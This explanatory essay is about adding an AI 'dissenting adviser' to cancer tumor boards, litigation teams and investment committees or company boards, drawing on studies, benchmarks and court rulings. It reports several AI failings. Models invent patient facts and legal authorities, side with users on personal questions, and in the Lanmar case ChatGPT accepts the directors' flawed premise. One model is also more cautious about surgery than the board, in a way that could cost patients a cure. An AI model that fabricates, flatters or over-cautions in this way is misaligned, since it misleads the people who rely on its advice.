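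Models can also change their answers when a question is repeated. In tests by Jo and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro departed from its first answer 12.8% of the time and GPT-4o 30.2%. Krollmann and colleagues ran each case three times and used the majority answer, but they warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a plausible minority recommendation. An adviser should run each case several times, and someone should read any minority answer before the software discards it.

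### Grading a second opinion

The AI Consilium benchmark by Bokov and colleagues grades medical opinions without asking whether they match a board. Physicians score each opinion from 0 (criterion not met) to 3 (fully convincing) on eight criteria. Three are especially useful for judging an objection:

- Grounding: do its important claims match the patient's file?
- Management: does it propose specific, justified actions, with timing and a reason to revise them?
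- Safety: does it deal with urgent risks, drug interactions and reasons to avoid a treatment?

An opinion that invents an important fact scores 0 for grounding. If the invented fact supports the treatment plan, the opinion can score no higher than 1 for management, so good writing can't make up for a false premise.

The benchmark used an automated judge for most of its scores. In validation, this judge differed from physicians by about half a point on management and about a full point on safety. A difference of about one point on a scale of 0 to 3 is too large for a hospital to rely on the judge for safety, so physicians should grade the safety of objections themselves.

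Bokov and colleagues also had each of eight models play a whole panel of specialists. The simulated specialists wrote separate opinions, then reviewed and revised a shared report for up to five rounds. They agreed unanimously in the first round in 39.6% of runs and eventually in 97.8%. The researchers warn that consensus is no substitute for measuring quality, and their results support this. Gemma-4-31B reached consensus in every run but ranked seventh of eight for the quality of its final reports. GPT-OSS-120B reached consensus least often and ranked second, although it also judged the reports, so the scores may be biased toward its own.

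Simulated specialists can also agree because the same model produces all their opinions. *TumorBoard* (2026), which describes a similar system for brain tumors, therefore proposes measuring "unsupported agreement." AI Consilium's final reports include unresolved disagreements, and a real board's record should too.

### One patient, from private opinions to the record

In this invented case, a 66-year-old man has cancer of the voice box. Before the meeting, four board members privately record their opinions.

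| Member | Choice | How sure | Most important fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Radiotherapy with cisplatin | 70% | The cartilage is intact |
| Radiation oncologist | Radiotherapy with cisplatin | 85% | Radiotherapy could save the voice box |
| Medical oncologist | Radiotherapy with cisplatin | 80% | He is active and lives independently |
| Specialist nurse | Unsure | – | He sings in a choir and would refuse to lose his voice |

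The nurse's information rules out surgery as a fallback, and the board provisionally chooses radiotherapy with cisplatin. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, but nobody mentions them because the form shows a normal kidney result. That result is a year old. The adviser, which read the whole file before the meeting, has already concluded that cisplatin is unsuitable, and it posts a minority report.

| Part | Report |
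|---|---|
| Claim | This patient should not receive cisplatin. |
| Evidence | Last week's laboratory report puts his kidney filtration at 41 ml per minute. The form's figure of 68 is a year old, and this hospital's limit for cisplatin is 50. |
| Probability that the board is wrong | 80%. "Wrong" means that a repeat test is also below 50. |
| What would change the adviser's mind | A repeat result of 50 or more. |
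| Cheapest check | Repeat the blood test today. If the result is below 50, keep the radiotherapy and change the drug. |

The last line, which connects each possible result to an action, resembles a system for complex lung cancer described in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The system lists treatment options, what doctors must check before each one, and a fallback. The researchers tested it with 250 physicians and scored how fully their plans covered what experts considered necessary. Physicians scored 53 out of 100 unaided, 61 when they could look up the same medical knowledge, and 66 with the system. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

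The medical oncologist replies for the board that she will repeat the test while her colleagues prepare the radiotherapy, so that the check delays nothing. The result is 43. The members vote again, and the secretary adds this to the patient's record:

> The provisional plan was radiotherapy with cisplatin. The AI adviser objected because the patient's kidney filtration was 41, below the limit of 50. A repeat test showed 43. The final plan is radiotherapy with cetuximab. The patient wants to keep his voice. The medical oncologist will explain the change to him on Thursday.

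This objection would probably score 3 for grounding, 3 for safety, and 2 or 3 for management, since the adviser didn't name another drug. Cisplatin can also damage hearing. If the adviser had instead based its objection on an invented hearing test, the objection would score 0 for grounding and at most 1 for management, even though cisplatin was unsuitable.

### Useful and harmful objections

The observational studies suggest where an adviser is most likely to find something the board has missed.

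| Objection | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Nobody has followed up a spot on the staging scan. | Ask the radiologist whether it needs another scan. |
| Ignored comorbidity | The patient has heart failure, and the proposed drug can weaken the heart. | Order a heart scan before the first dose. |
| Eligible trial | An open trial accepts this tumor, but only before treatment starts. | Call the trial coordinator. |
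| Patient preference | A clinic letter says the patient would refuse a permanent colostomy bag. | Phone the patient. |

The missing test is close to what happened in Mainz. The same study also found that the models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy that was plainly in the file, which could lead to a harmful objection. If the man with voice box cancer had already received a full dose of radiation to his neck, and the board reluctantly recommended surgery, an adviser that missed the earlier treatment might object that radiotherapy would save his voice. The objection would be persuasive because it matched his wishes, but a second full dose could severely damage his throat.

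An adviser's caution can also harm patients. In four of the bile duct cases in Aachen, GPT-5.4's advice was more cautious about surgery than the board's. The surgeons operated on all four patients and completely removed the tumor in at least two, who had no serious complications and were still alive when the researchers reported their results. If the board had followed the model's advice, those two might have lost their chance of a cure or had to wait for it.

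### When the board overrules a correct objection

Suppose the board had dismissed the warning about cisplatin, and the patient's kidneys had failed. His doctors should tell him what happened, including that the adviser had raised the risk and why the board went ahead. It would have been better to tell him about the warning before treatment, when he could still have asked for another drug.

When members of a tumor board disagree, the patient may hear a one-sided account of the options. Hamilton, Heaven and colleagues (2016) observed 35 meetings and 37 clinics at three English head and neck cancer centers for *Multidisciplinary team decision-making in cancer and the absent patient*. Board members recognized that the doctor who presents the options may describe them in a way that favors the doctor's own preference. The same could happen to an AI's objection, particularly if the doctor explaining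 it had rejected it. A board could reduce this risk by giving the patient a short written account of the objection and the reply when the objection remains unresolved and could affect the patient's choice.

The objection should also be kept permanently in the patient's medical record. In an international survey by the American Society of Clinical Oncology, *Global Practice and Efficiency of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards*, only 53.6% of respondents said that notes from board meetings went into that record. If the objection exists only in the vendor's log, the next doctor to treat the patient won't see it. The board should record its reasons at the time and never edit them after learning the outcome. Hospitals should also ask their lawyers whether the full log is legally part of the medical record, because the rules differ between countries.

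Doctors worry about how such a record would look in court. Speaking of wrong decisions guided by AI, one psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "When that happens, who's at fault?" An experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of how people judge a doctor who rejects AI advice. It described a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. Her doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, with or against an AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

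| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Rejecting the AI's advice lowered a doctor's rating by 0.42 points with either dose. The doctor who rejected advice to follow standard care received the lowest rating, and the study's 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts, also rated that doctor lowest. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable.

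A board would have the most trouble defending a decision to dismiss the cisplatin warning, because the warning cited the hospital's own limit. Rejecting an unusual treatment would be easier to defend. But the experiment involved a single doctor rather than a board, and it measured opinions about an invented case, not court decisions. It also did not test whether a written reason for rejecting the advice would help.

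Fear of liability could also make the board worse at judging objections. If members believe every objection they reject may be used against them, they may accept weak ones to protect themselves, which raises the adviser's threshold for speaking. They may also press the hospital to stop keeping the log, and without it nobody can tell whether the adviser is any good. A hospital should make clear that members may reject an objection as long as they check the facts and write down why.

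## Using a dissenting adviser in a legal team

Unlike a tumor board, a legal team deciding whether to settle a lawsuit has the job of arguing for one side. Its members spend months looking for evidence that helps their client, then have to predict how a judge or jury will see the case after hearing both sides. If they overrate their chances, the client may refuse an offer worth taking.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

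In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American litigators to each choose a case due for trial within about a year, name the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and estimate the chance of getting that or better. Their estimates averaged 64%. When the cases were over, 57% of the lawyers had reached their goal.

The errors were much larger among lawyers with strong views. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average estimate of 81% but succeeded 63% of the time. The 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. A legal team therefore needs an adviser that can also object when the team is too pessimistic.

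Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were about as confident as the others and succeeded about as often. Lawyers may learn little from their results because they remember them too favorably. Afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, and two-thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the outcome.

The lawyers set their own goals and 59% of the cases settled, so these figures are not win rates at trial. The researchers also lost 378 of the 859 lawyers who first took part, mostly because courts postponed their trials.

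### Listing the weaknesses

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students. They paired the students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they did not settle, the plaintiff received what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. The results counted towards the students' grades.

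Before negotiating, each student privately predicted the judge's award. In about half of the pairs, both students first read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their case, then listed the weaknesses in their own.

| | No list | Both sides listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
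| Combined legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The list seems to have mattered more than the warning. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponent but thought they were immune to it.

But Goodman-Delahunty's group tried something similar with real lawyers, and it failed. Before asking for a forecast, they asked 212 of the lawyers why they might miss their goal. These lawyers' average forecast was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers', and 18 of the 212 gave no reason at all. The researchers suspect that people are more attached to a real case of their own than to one an experimenter assigned them. This seems plausible, and it is a reason to have someone without a stake in the case write the list of reasons. The researchers also warn that lawyers may dismiss an outsider's assessment if they don't like it.

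Both students in each pair made a list, but an adviser would correct only one side of a real dispute. The adviser's benefit is also harder to measure than the number of settlements, because a team can settle for too little.

### What the adviser should produce

Before the team discusses an offer, the adviser should set out the opponent's best case, name the weakest element of the team's case and state the probability of losing. The weakest element matters because a plaintiff usually has to prove every element of a claim. A team that is 90% sure of each of four independent elements has only a 66% chance of proving them all.

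A long list of ways to lose can make a legal team too pessimistic. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that lawyers consider an outcome more likely when it is described in more detail. The adviser should therefore describe the ways to win just as fully, and its probabilities for all the outcomes should add up to 100%.

The adviser also shouldn't know which side it is working for when it makes its forecast. In earlier experiments by Babcock and colleagues, people who learned their role only after reading the case showed no self-serving bias. A builder can imitate this by giving the adviser both sides' court filings and the evidence, leaving out the team's strategy memos, and asking it to estimate the chance that the plaintiff wins.

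Recent tests of language models give some reason for this precaution. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models sided with the user far more often on personal choices than on easily checked facts. A lawsuit involves both checkable facts and matters of judgment, so these results don't show how far a model would favor a client. A team can test this by giving the adviser the same file twice, once as the plaintiff's lawyers and once as the defendant's. If the adviser gives the plaintiff a 70% chance of winning in the first run and 50% in the second, its estimate is favoring whichever side asks.

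Knowing the law isn't enough to forecast the outcome of a case. The best models did well on questions about Colombian law, but those questions had right answers, whereas a verdict may depend on which witness the jury believes. Past judgments are also a poor test of forecasting if the model is given the judge's summary of the facts, because the judge wrote it after deciding who should win.

### Moot courts and uninvolved colleagues

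Law firms already challenge their own cases, for example in moot courts, where a lawyer rehearses an argument in front of colleagues who play the judges. This shows which questions the lawyer can't answer, but it often happens shortly before the hearing, when the client has already paid for most of the preparation.

A review by an uninvolved lawyer can happen earlier, and it is closer to authentic dissent because the reviewer gives a real opinion. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend such reviews, especially for senior partners, who they think are often the most overconfident and the least likely to be reviewed, though their own data don't show that more experienced lawyers are more overconfident. *More Than a Feelin'* recommends research with small groups as another outside check before settlement, since loyalty to a client can blind lawyers to the weaknesses in their case.

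An AI adviser can reread the whole file whenever a new document arrives, which few firms would pay a partner to do. But it can't judge from a transcript how a nervous witness will come across in court. For a large case, it makes sense to use both a colleague and an AI adviser, and to have each record a forecast before seeing the other's.

### A settlement in numbers

Suppose a food company is suing a supplier for $1 million over defective packaging. Going to trial would cost the company another $150,000, which it can't recover even if it wins. If p is its chance of winning, D the damages and C the remaining costs, then

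lowest acceptable offer = pD − C

The company has to prove that the packaging was defective and that it complained in time. Its lawyers are 90% sure of each, which gives them an 81% chance of winning if the two are independent. They should refuse any offer below $660,000.

The adviser agrees about the defect but finds that the company complained 34 days after delivery, while the contract allows 30. It puts the chance of winning on that point at 70%, so the overall chance falls to 63%. The same gap appeared among Goodman-Delahunty's most confident civil lawyers.

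| Chance of winning | Lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|
| 81%, the team's forecast | $660,000 |
| 63%, the adviser's forecast | $480,000 |
| 48%, the success rate of the gloomy lawyers | $330,000 |
| 27%, the gloomy lawyers' forecast | $120,000 |

The supplier, which also faces $150,000 in costs, thinks the company has a 40% chance of winning. It should pay up to $550,000 to settle, which is the $400,000 it expects to lose at trial plus the $150,000 it would save in costs. Under the team's forecast, the company wants at least $660,000, so no deal is possible. Under the adviser's forecast, any settlement between $480,000 and $550,000 leaves both sides better off than they expect to be at trial.

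If the supplier offers the full $550,000, the company should accept when its chance of winning is below 70%, since 0.70 × $1,000,000 − $150,000 = $550,000. The lawyers and the adviser therefore only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 70%, not on an exact number. If the adviser's 63% is right, refusing the offer loses $70,000 on average. The last two rows show the opposite mistake, in which a pessimistic team could accept $210,000 less than its case is worth.

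The formula assumes the company cares only about the average result. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost might sensibly accept less. The client decides whether to settle, so the lawyers should show the client both forecasts and explain why they differ.

### When the authority doesn't support the objection

Language models sometimes invent authorities, the court rulings and statutes that lawyers use to support an argument. The law firm Ropes & Gray's list of AI court orders includes *Berg v. United Airlines*. In that case, a Colorado federal court found in October 2025 that inaccurate citations from a plaintiff's misuse of AI had violated Rule 11, which requires people to check what they file.

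A made-up legal authority in an internal objection may be harder to catch than one in a court filing, because no judge or opponent will look it up. If the objection persuades the team to settle, the case ends before anyone tests the objection.

A real ruling that the adviser has misread is even more dangerous, because a quick search will confirm that the ruling exists. Suppose the adviser based its 70% on an appeal ruling that it thinks bars every late complaint. The ruling actually bars late complaints only when the delay harmed the supplier, and here it probably didn't. Correcting the error raises the chance on that point to 85%, the overall chance to about 77% and the lowest acceptable offer to $615,000. A company that had already accepted $550,000 would have given up $65,000 on average, with no way to reopen the deal.

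A lawyer should therefore check each authority before the team discusses the objection:

1. Find the ruling in a legal database, without asking the adviser or another chatbot for it.
2. Read the passage and confirm that the court itself decided the point. The adviser may have quoted a dissenting judge or the losing side's argument.
3. Compare the facts and the jurisdiction with the team's own case.
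4. Check whether a later court has overturned or narrowed the ruling.

If the authority fails any of these steps, the adviser should redo its forecast without that authority. The team should still keep the facts the adviser found, since the complaint was four days late either way.

### Can the other side read the objections?

A written account of a case's weakest points would be very useful to the opponent. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Two protections limit discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and most strongly protects the lawyers' own thinking.

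In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the best-known ruling on whether exchanges with AI are legally protected, a federal judge in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The executive, accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to outline his defense. Judge Rakoff found no privilege because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. He found no work product because the documents neither came from the lawyers nor reflected their strategy.

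Other courts have since been more protective, mostly in civil cases. One reason, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*, is that the federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyers. The table draws on the law firm Crowell's list of rulings (2026) and, for the Texas case, on National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026).

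| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Michigan, February | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected |
| *United States v. Heppner*, New York, February | Criminal defendant acting on his own | Not protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, Colorado, March | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, except the name of the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas, June | Non-lawyer at the company suing | Protected, but the company must say which discovery materials it shared |
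| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach*, Florida, October | Defendant | No blanket protection; the defendant must justify each document |

None of these people was a lawyer using an adviser to test a client's case, a use that looks safer even under Rakoff's reasoning. He wrote that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed the defendant to use it. But the Florida ruling means a team can't assume protection for everything its adviser writes, and the rules differ in other countries.

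Expert witnesses are an exception. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* describes a case in which a court let the other side see a testifying expert's AI prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes another case, in which a judge held that the prompts an expert's team had used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. A legal team should therefore keep its adviser's objections away from any expert who will testify.

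Giving the adviser the case file can also break a court order. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a December 2 ruling against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark. Tillman had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents without first certifying the safeguards that the order required. He argued he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive, but the judge disagreed.

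### What to write down

A team that keeps no record can't learn whether its adviser's forecasts are any good, and destroying documents relevant to a lawsuit can bring penalties. Companies may also have to explain missing records to prosecutors. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) describes a December 3 Justice Department memo that tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records show how it used AI and what the AI did. The memo creates no new legal duty, but it brings up the practice of having AI providers store nothing.

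It is safer to keep a short record and write it as if the opponent might one day read it. A lawyer should request the analysis in writing, name the lawsuit it is for, and use a service whose contract keeps the material confidential. In the packaging case, the objection could read:

> The company's lawyers requested this note for the packaging lawsuit. The contract allows 30 days for complaints, and the company complained on day 34. The estimated chance of losing on this point is 30%. The team still needs to check whether the delay harmed the supplier.

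This gives the team what it needs without speculating about anyone's honesty. It doesn't hide the late complaint, since privilege protects what lawyers and clients say to each other about a fact but not the fact itself.

To check calibration, the firm can keep a separate list with a code name for each case, the goal, the team's forecast, the adviser's forecast and the result. Someone outside the team should compare the outcome with the written goal and record the result, because many of the lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty's study remembered a missed goal as a success. Before the first forecast is entered, the firm's lawyers should decide who may see the list and how long to keep it.

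## Using a dissenting adviser on an investment committee or company board

An investment committee decides which deals to fund, and a company board approves a firm's largest decisions, such as buying another company. Either can approve a bad deal or refuse a good one. An adviser that only attacks proposals helps prevent the first mistake but makes the second more likely, so its builder needs to know which mistake does more damage.

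### One champion is enough

A venture capital fund buys stakes in young companies, most of which fail. The fund can lose only what it invested in a company, but a rare success can return a hundred times that. Turning down a company that would have succeeded is therefore often a more expensive mistake than backing one that fails.

Malenko, Nanda and colleagues found in *Catching outliers* that major venture funds let a single partner who champions an early-stage deal approve it alone. The funds say they do this to "catch outliers". The same funds require a majority for later-stage deals, and an earlier version of the research, *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), adds that some require unanimity.

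The researchers explain the rule with a model in which each partner judges a different side of a company, such as its technology or its market. An outstanding company may excel on one side and have real flaws on the others, giving most partners a sound reason to vote against it. Letting one champion decide makes sense if a few companies are worth far more than the rest.

In a hypothetical example, five partners at a fund judge 100 companies. Two are great companies that would each earn the fund $50 million, and the other 98 are bad ones that would each lose the $1 million invested. Each partner independently has a 40% chance of backing a great company and a 10% chance of backing a bad one.

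| Votes needed | Great companies funded | Bad companies funded | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1.84 of 2 | 40 of 98 | $52 million |
| Three of five | 0.63 of 2 | 0.8 of 98 | $31 million |
| All five | 0.02 of 2 | almost none | $1 million |

If a great company earned only $20 million, the champion rule would lose about $3 million and the majority rule would make $12 million. The champion rule also requires enough money for about 42 investments.

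The voting rule also determines how much an objection can change. Suppose all five partners favor a sound deal, the adviser wrongly objects, and each partner has an independent 10% chance of believing it. Under unanimity, the deal fails 41% of the time, because one lost vote is enough to block it. Under majority rule, it fails less than 1% of the time, and under the champion rule almost never. But an early-stage outlier may have only one champion, in which case the deal fails 10% of the time. In practice, partners hear the same argument and tend to change their minds together, so the gap between unanimity and the other rules would be smaller.

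### Attacking every deal

Lenders and acquirers face the opposite payoffs. A lender earns a little interest on a good loan but can lose most of the money on a bad one. A company that overpays for a rival may spend years absorbing the loss, but if it walks away, it can usually look for another target.

In the next example, a venture fund, a lender and an acquirer have each provisionally approved $50 million of deals. An adviser argues against every deal. Each committee then drops half of its bad deals and 30% of its good ones, so it accepts correct objections about 1.7 times as often as incorrect ones. The ratio for the physicians in Chanda's experiment was about 1.8.

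| | Venture fund | Lender | Acquirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals | 50 stakes of $1 million | 50 loans of $1 million | 10 purchases of $5 million |
| Good deals | 1 gains $99 million | 46 earn $80,000 each | 6 gain $1 million each |
| Bad deals | 49 lose $1 million each | 4 lose $700,000 each | 4 lose $1.5 million each |
| Losses avoided | $24.5 million | $1.4 million | $3 million |
| Gains given up, on average | $29.7 million | $1.1 million | $1.8 million |
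| Effect of the adviser | −$5.2 million | +$0.3 million | +$1.2 million |

The venture figures probably make the adviser look better than it is. If outliers tend to have obvious flaws, the adviser's arguments against the one great company could be as persuasive as its arguments against a bad one. The fund would then drop the great company half of the time, and its expected profit would fall by half, or $25 million.

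At these rates, attacking every deal helps only when total losses on bad deals exceed 60% of total gains on good ones. For the lender, it helps if four loans in 50 default, but not if only three do. A careful lender, too, would therefore do better with an adviser that objects only above a threshold.

For early-stage deals, a venture fund could reverse the adviser's job and have it argue for companies the partners are about to refuse. With $1 million at stake and $99 million to gain, the earlier threshold formula implies that an argument needs only about a 1% chance of being right to break even, if partners heed right and wrong arguments equally often. More companies would pass that test than the fund could afford, so the adviser could defend one refused company per meeting and name the one way it might be exceptional. For later-stage deals, where the partners vote by majority and more of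 the risk is overpaying, it could go back to questioning approvals.

A fund can also check this kind of dissent more easily than a tumor board can, because other investors often back the companies it refuses. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of famous companies it turned down, including Google. But such a list makes refusals look worse than they were, so a fund testing its adviser should follow every company the adviser defended, including those that failed.

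### Dissent on the public record

Company boards rarely publish how their directors voted. Several central banks do, so outsiders can compare a dissenter's votes with what happened next.

In the summer of 2008, the Bank of England's nine-member rate-setting committee held interest rates at 5%. David Blanchflower kept voting for a cut and losing, while another member voted for a rise in July and August. In October, as the financial crisis deepened, the committee unanimously cut rates by half a point, and by March 2009 rates were at 0.5%.

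The economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found a broader pattern in which the Bank's votes helped to predict its later decisions. The Bank tended to cut rates later when the average rate members voted for was below the rate the committee set, and to raise them when it was above. Recorded dissent therefore held information about future rates that the decision alone did not.

But predicting that colleagues will change their minds is different from judging the economy correctly. Andrew Sentance voted for higher rates at every meeting from June 2010 until he left the committee in May 2011. Inflation reached 5.2% that autumn, far above the 2% target, but later fell without a rise in rates. Nobody can know whether the earlier rise he wanted would have served Britain better. Even a committee with a perfect voting record can be unable to tell what would have happened had it chosen differently,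 and the same problem makes an AI adviser hard to judge.

Publicity can also discourage dissent. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish delayed transcripts of their meetings. An AI adviser has no reputation to protect, so a committee can keep a full record of its objections without making it less likely to object.

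Unlike an AI adviser, the people who overrule it have reputations to protect. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models committees whose members lose esteem if they vote for an innovation that fails, with the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees as an example. A written AI objection could add to that loss, because colleagues can point to the warning that the innovation's supporters ignored. Nobody writes a similar document when a fund turns down a company that becomes as successful as Google. A venture fund that logs objections to approvals should also log the case for companies it turns down, or its partners will learn that refusing is safer.

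### What boards do with AI now

The frequent acquirer whose director asks an AI to argue against every deal is better placed to benefit than a venture fund would be, but no published figures show whether it has benefited. Birchall also describes a chief executive who has an AI play an activist investor, someone who buys shares in a company and campaigns to change how it is run. This gives the AI a definite point of view and a set of likely demands, which may be more useful than a general instruction to disagree. But the AI is still playing an assigned role, and a real activist may attack something else.

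Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support its boardroom, the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to do so. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyze material before meetings and reduce bias. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, says in his lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the tool comes from Board Intelligence, the firm whose chief executive imagined an AI interrupting to say "I disagree". Lloyds describes its use as a trial, mostly for preparation. A tool that checks for bias before a meeting may prompt a director to dissent, but it doesn't voice dissent during the meeting.

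Some uses come closer to live dissent. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes a university leader who has seen an AI challenge participants in strategy sessions in real time, using earlier documents to expose gaps in their thinking. Birchall reports that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate. This is worrying because online volunteers in Chiang's experiment treated a poor risk score as a tiebreaker.

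Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 and appointed an AI called SKAI to its board with voting rights. The fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. An AI that votes is no longer an adviser as defined here, because humans no longer make the whole decision. On an evenly split board, SKAI's vote could decide the outcome even if its reasons persuaded nobody.

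Companies announced AI directors well before language models worked well. In 2014, the Hong Kong venture firm Deep Knowledge Ventures named an algorithm called VITAL to its board, although Bell notes that it had only observer status. In 2018, Salesforce's chief executive said he brought an AI to weekly staff meetings and asked for its assessment after everyone had spoken. This order is sensible regardless of how good the AI's answers were, because the staff committed to their own views before hearing them.

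### When every director asks the same tool

Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, warned in Birchall's report that AI could become a new source of boardroom groupthink. He worries that directors will rely heavily on a tool that looks impartial and that few of them understand.

If five directors each have a 20% chance of misjudging a deal, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If three of them follow the same AI, which is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, however the other two vote. The five votes may still look independent, particularly if the three directors consulted the AI privately.

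Private use of AI for board work is common. Shadow AI Watch (2026) cites a survey of more than 500 board professionals in which 69% had used it in the previous six months. ChatGPT was the most common tool, at 48%. The paper also cites a survey of directors of American public companies, in which only 22% of boards had formal policies on AI governance or ethics. Software companies that sell to boards ran or co-sponsored both surveys, so the respondents may be keener on technology than directors in general.

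A panel of AIs wouldn't necessarily help, since models often share errors. Members can protect some of their independence by judging the deal before they consult any AI, and by telling the secretary which tools they used. The adviser should also work from contracts and accounts rather than a summary that management wrote with the same model. Otherwise the board paper, the directors' notes and the adviser's report could all share the same omission and seem to confirm one another.

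### What courts expect of directors

The most detailed judicial comments on these habits come from Australia. In *ASIC v Bekier*, decided in March 2026, the corporate regulator ASIC sued former executives and directors of the casino group Star Entertainment. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer mishandled money-laundering risks. The court cleared all seven non-executive directors.

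The case did not depend on anyone's use of AI, so Justice Michael Lee's remarks about AI do not bind other courts. But they address the volume of information boards receive, a problem every adviser of this kind raises. According to the court's own summary, reproduced on Dundas Lawyers' page on the judgment (2026), boards must control the information they receive and cannot use its volume as an excuse. Mondaq's *The art and science of company minutes* notes that Lee also recognized that nobody can realistically evaluate every page of a large set of board papers before each meeting.

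An AI summary is an obvious solution to that problem. Lee had no objection to it in principle, but he opposed a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries that no board policy covers. Technology may help directors understand the papers, but it can't replace their judgment, and their legal duty of care remains personal.

The case also bears on who should receive an adviser's objections. Star's chief executive failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG that identified weaknesses in the company's defenses against money laundering, and its legal chief failed to inform the board properly about other risks. If an AI adviser's warnings reach only the executives it criticizes, they could be mishandled in the same way.

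*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, decided in July 2026, shows what can happen when directors who already agree ask an AI for help. Three men, all directors, controlled equal shares of Lanmar, a defense consultancy. Two of them became dissatisfied with the third, Drew Landes, and asked ChatGPT what to do. Cole and Cooper explain in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* that ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee and produced a plan that ended with his removal from any management role. The two directors then shut him out of the finances, meetings and a major government tender.

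Landes told the pair in writing that he was a director, not staff, but they carried on, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. Justice Ashley Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law. He found that the pair's treatment of Landes's company was oppressive, which in company law means commercially unfair, and ordered a receiver to sell all the shares.

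The legal wrong lay in excluding an owner without a reasonable offer for his shares, and in stopping dividends, not in using ChatGPT. Black accepted that the two directors probably believed their complaints about Landes. But ChatGPT answered their question when it needed to challenge the premise. A useful dissenter would have pointed out that Landes was an owner and told them to see a lawyer. Landes himself did dissent, and he was right on this point.

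QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) describes a similar case in Delaware. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, with up to $250 million more to follow. It then fired the studio's leaders, following a strategy from ChatGPT rather than from its lawyers, and the court found that the firings breached the purchase agreement.

Directors can't pass responsibility to the adviser. Australian law allows only human adults to be directors, and they may delegate their powers only to people or committees. Better Boards quotes Bell's conclusion that "there is no power to delegate to AI". A board that drops a deal because its adviser objected has therefore made that decision itself, and needs reasons for it just as it would for going ahead.

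The standard of care expected of directors may also rise. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors may find it harder to excuse missing a risk that available tools could have identified. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells such tools, and no court in these cases held directors to that standard.

### Minutes when the board overrules the AI

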